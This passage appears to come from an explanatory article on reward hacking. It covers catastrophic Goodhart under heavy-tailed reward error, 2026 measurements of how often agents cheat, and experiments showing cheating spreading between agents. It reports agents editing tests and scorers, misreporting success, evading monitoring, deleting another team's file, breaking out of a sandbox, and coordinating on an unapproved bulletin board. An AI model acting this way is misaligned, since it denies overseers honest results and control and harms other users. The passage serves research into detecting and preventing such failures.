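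$$w \ln\frac{w}{M^{-2}} \approx \frac{2}{\ln M},$$

which falls to zero as $M$ grows. These answers contribute at least $M/(\ln M)^2$ to the average reward, which grows without limit.

| $M$ | Share of answers with an error above $M$ | KL divergence | Contribution to the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 2.1% | 0.19 nats | at least 21 |
| $10^6$ | 0.52% | 0.11 nats | at least 5,200 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.13% | 0.06 nats | at least 1.3 billion |

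The true value doesn't improve, because the policy favors these answers for their errors, which are independent of their value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that it can happen with any heavy-tailed reward. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. A language model can carry out such a policy, since any distribution over complete texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities.

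The derivation of the tilted policy fails here because $Z$ is infinite at every $T$. No penalty per nat, however large, makes the objective finite. The same fact appears in Touchette's example of power-law variables, whose average has a rate function of zero everywhere.

The heavy-tailed case is an example of condensation, in which a single large jump replaces many small shifts. If two standard normal variables add up to 10, the most likely split is 5 and 5, which has an improbability of about 25 nats, compared with 50 nats for 10 and 0. With $M^{-2}$ tails, a single value above 10 is more likely than two values above 5, with an improbability of 4.6 nats compared with 6.4.

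The two cases would also look different to someone checking the trained model. With normal variables at $T = 0.5$, nearly every answer changes a little, and the change is visible in a small sample. In the table's second row, only one answer in 190 is unusual. A reviewer who read 100 answers would have a 59 percent chance of seeing only ordinary ones, even though the average reward had risen by thousands.

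Selecting answers by a threshold can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if one keeps only answers whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. Best-of-$n$ should behave similarly for very large $n$, but its $n\,p(x)$ limit still applies, so finding an extremely rare error takes an extremely large number of draws.

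### Is the error heavy-tailed?

The theorem establishes that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, possibly along with the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. Once hacks supply most of the reward, the policy loses little reward by giving up quality to make them more extreme, so the true value probably returns gradually to its starting level.

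Bounding the reward rules out the unlimited version of this failure. Every model that reads texts of limited length already has a bounded reward, because it has finitely many possible inputs, but the bound may be too high to help. Tightening the bound can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. For example, if a trading program's reward stopped falling past a certain loss, the program would have no incentive to keep its largest losses from growing.

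Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores for the random strings looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

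Sampling provides little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with a faster variant of GCG, an algorithm used to find jailbreaks. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model, and had an improbability of 1,340 nats. A policy that used this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. A developer could keep the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers with the same KL divergence. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search could easily have missed higher-scoring texts, and both models are old and small by present standards.

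Optimization can still fail when the reward model's error is light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing a reward model too hard makes the answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of the answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues think the error isn't independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of true value. The true value is a standard normal variable. The scorer's error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A score of 10, the sum of value and error, could come from a true value of 10, with an improbability of about 50 nats, or from a mediocre answer with an error of about 9, with an improbability of about 10 nats. High scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of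 the average true value at 0, though the formula seems to give 1. Either way, more optimization stops producing better answers.

A policy may need to change only slightly to cheat on coding tests. The reward is usually just pass or fail, so no answer can earn an extreme score. But if one test contains a mistake that makes every correct program fail, only cheating answers can pass. A policy that starts out cheating 7 percent of the time can then reach a perfect score by always cheating, with a KL divergence of only 2.7 nats from the starting policy.

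### How often agents cheat

The theory so far treats hacks as rare under the starting policy, but tests of current models suggest that many aren't. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

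*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant by Gray Swan. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

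The last column below gives the chance of at least one cheat in ten runs, assuming each run has the average chance of cheating. This matters for best-of-$n$ because a scorer that rates the cheat highest will pick it whenever it appears.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
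| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The improbability of cheating ranges from 4.8 nats for the most honest model (a cheating rate of about 0.8 percent) to 0.5 nats for the least honest (about 60 percent). Even on a task with a 0.8 percent rate, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 runs would return a cheat 55 percent of the time.

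An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would one that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. Training against that one scenario might fix the first model but barely affect the second. The samples are also small. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among the better models is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance.

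The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Figures from real work are lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2 percent. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

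Some cheating also goes unnoticed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded hacks on a large scale. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on many production environments with exploitable scoring. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without their usual efforts to prevent reward hacking. The model learned to hack, and Faisal reports that the hacking carried over into more serious misbehavior.

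### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's failure can change another's chance of failing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to alter or bypass tests or to write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Each agent could read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its work. Vaid counted it as a cheat if the agent edited the tests or wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

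When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

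Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

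This kind of copying invalidates any estimate that multiplies the agents' separate failure rates. If 16 agents each cheated independently 4 percent of the time, the improbability of all 16 cheating would be 51.5 nats. But if all the agents then see the first round's cheats, marked as accepted, and each honest agent copies one with a probability of 94 percent, the chance that all 16 end up cheating is 19 percent, or 1.6 nats. Nobody has retrained or attacked the model, so a penalty on KL divergence during training wouldn't reflect the change.

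Cheats that agents are likely to come up with on their own may also spread more easily. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, while only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. The two kinds of cheat may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that searching for likely failures would be a useful way to find the cheats that agents most readily copy from each other.

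Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

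Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater, so even a very contagious failure may depend on the task.

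The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository, ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times, and got a similar result. No run copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. Vaid's results suggest another explanation, that the Claude model was less inclined to copy. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

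Cheats have also spread without an experimenter planting them. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents that Google DeepMind assigned to 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. 14 percent of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating, but Vaid notes that they had no means of stopping it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scorer. Agents in that test also broke out of their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

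Warnings from honest agents worked well in Vaid's experiments if they came early. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.
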